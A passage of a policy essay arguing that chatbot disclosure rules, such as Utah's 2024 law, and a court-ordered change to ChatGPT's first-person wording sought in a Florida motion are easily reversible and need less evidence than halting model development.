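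A rule that chatbots must disclose that they are machines differs on almost every row. Legislators can change it if it annoys people or fails to inform them. Utah passed a disclosure law for generative AI in 2024 and narrowed it the following year. Most of the useful evidence, such as whether people notice the message and whether it changes what they tell the chatbot, comes from having the rule in force. Delaying the rule preserves little flexibility, because the legislature could repeal it later, and during the delay some people will mistake a machine for a person.

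A mistake could still be serious for someone who is lonely or in a mental health crisis and has come to rely on a chatbot. A blunt reminder might protect one such person and distress another. Studying the wording with the people most affected could therefore be worthwhile, even though legislators can change the rule. The risk doesn't justify a year's delay or a review of AI policy as a whole.

In its motion, Florida asks the court both to limit new models and to restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT refers to itself and change it back within days. A judge could sensibly order an experiment with the wording on much weaker evidence than an order to stop building models would need, because the experiment would be so easy to reverse.
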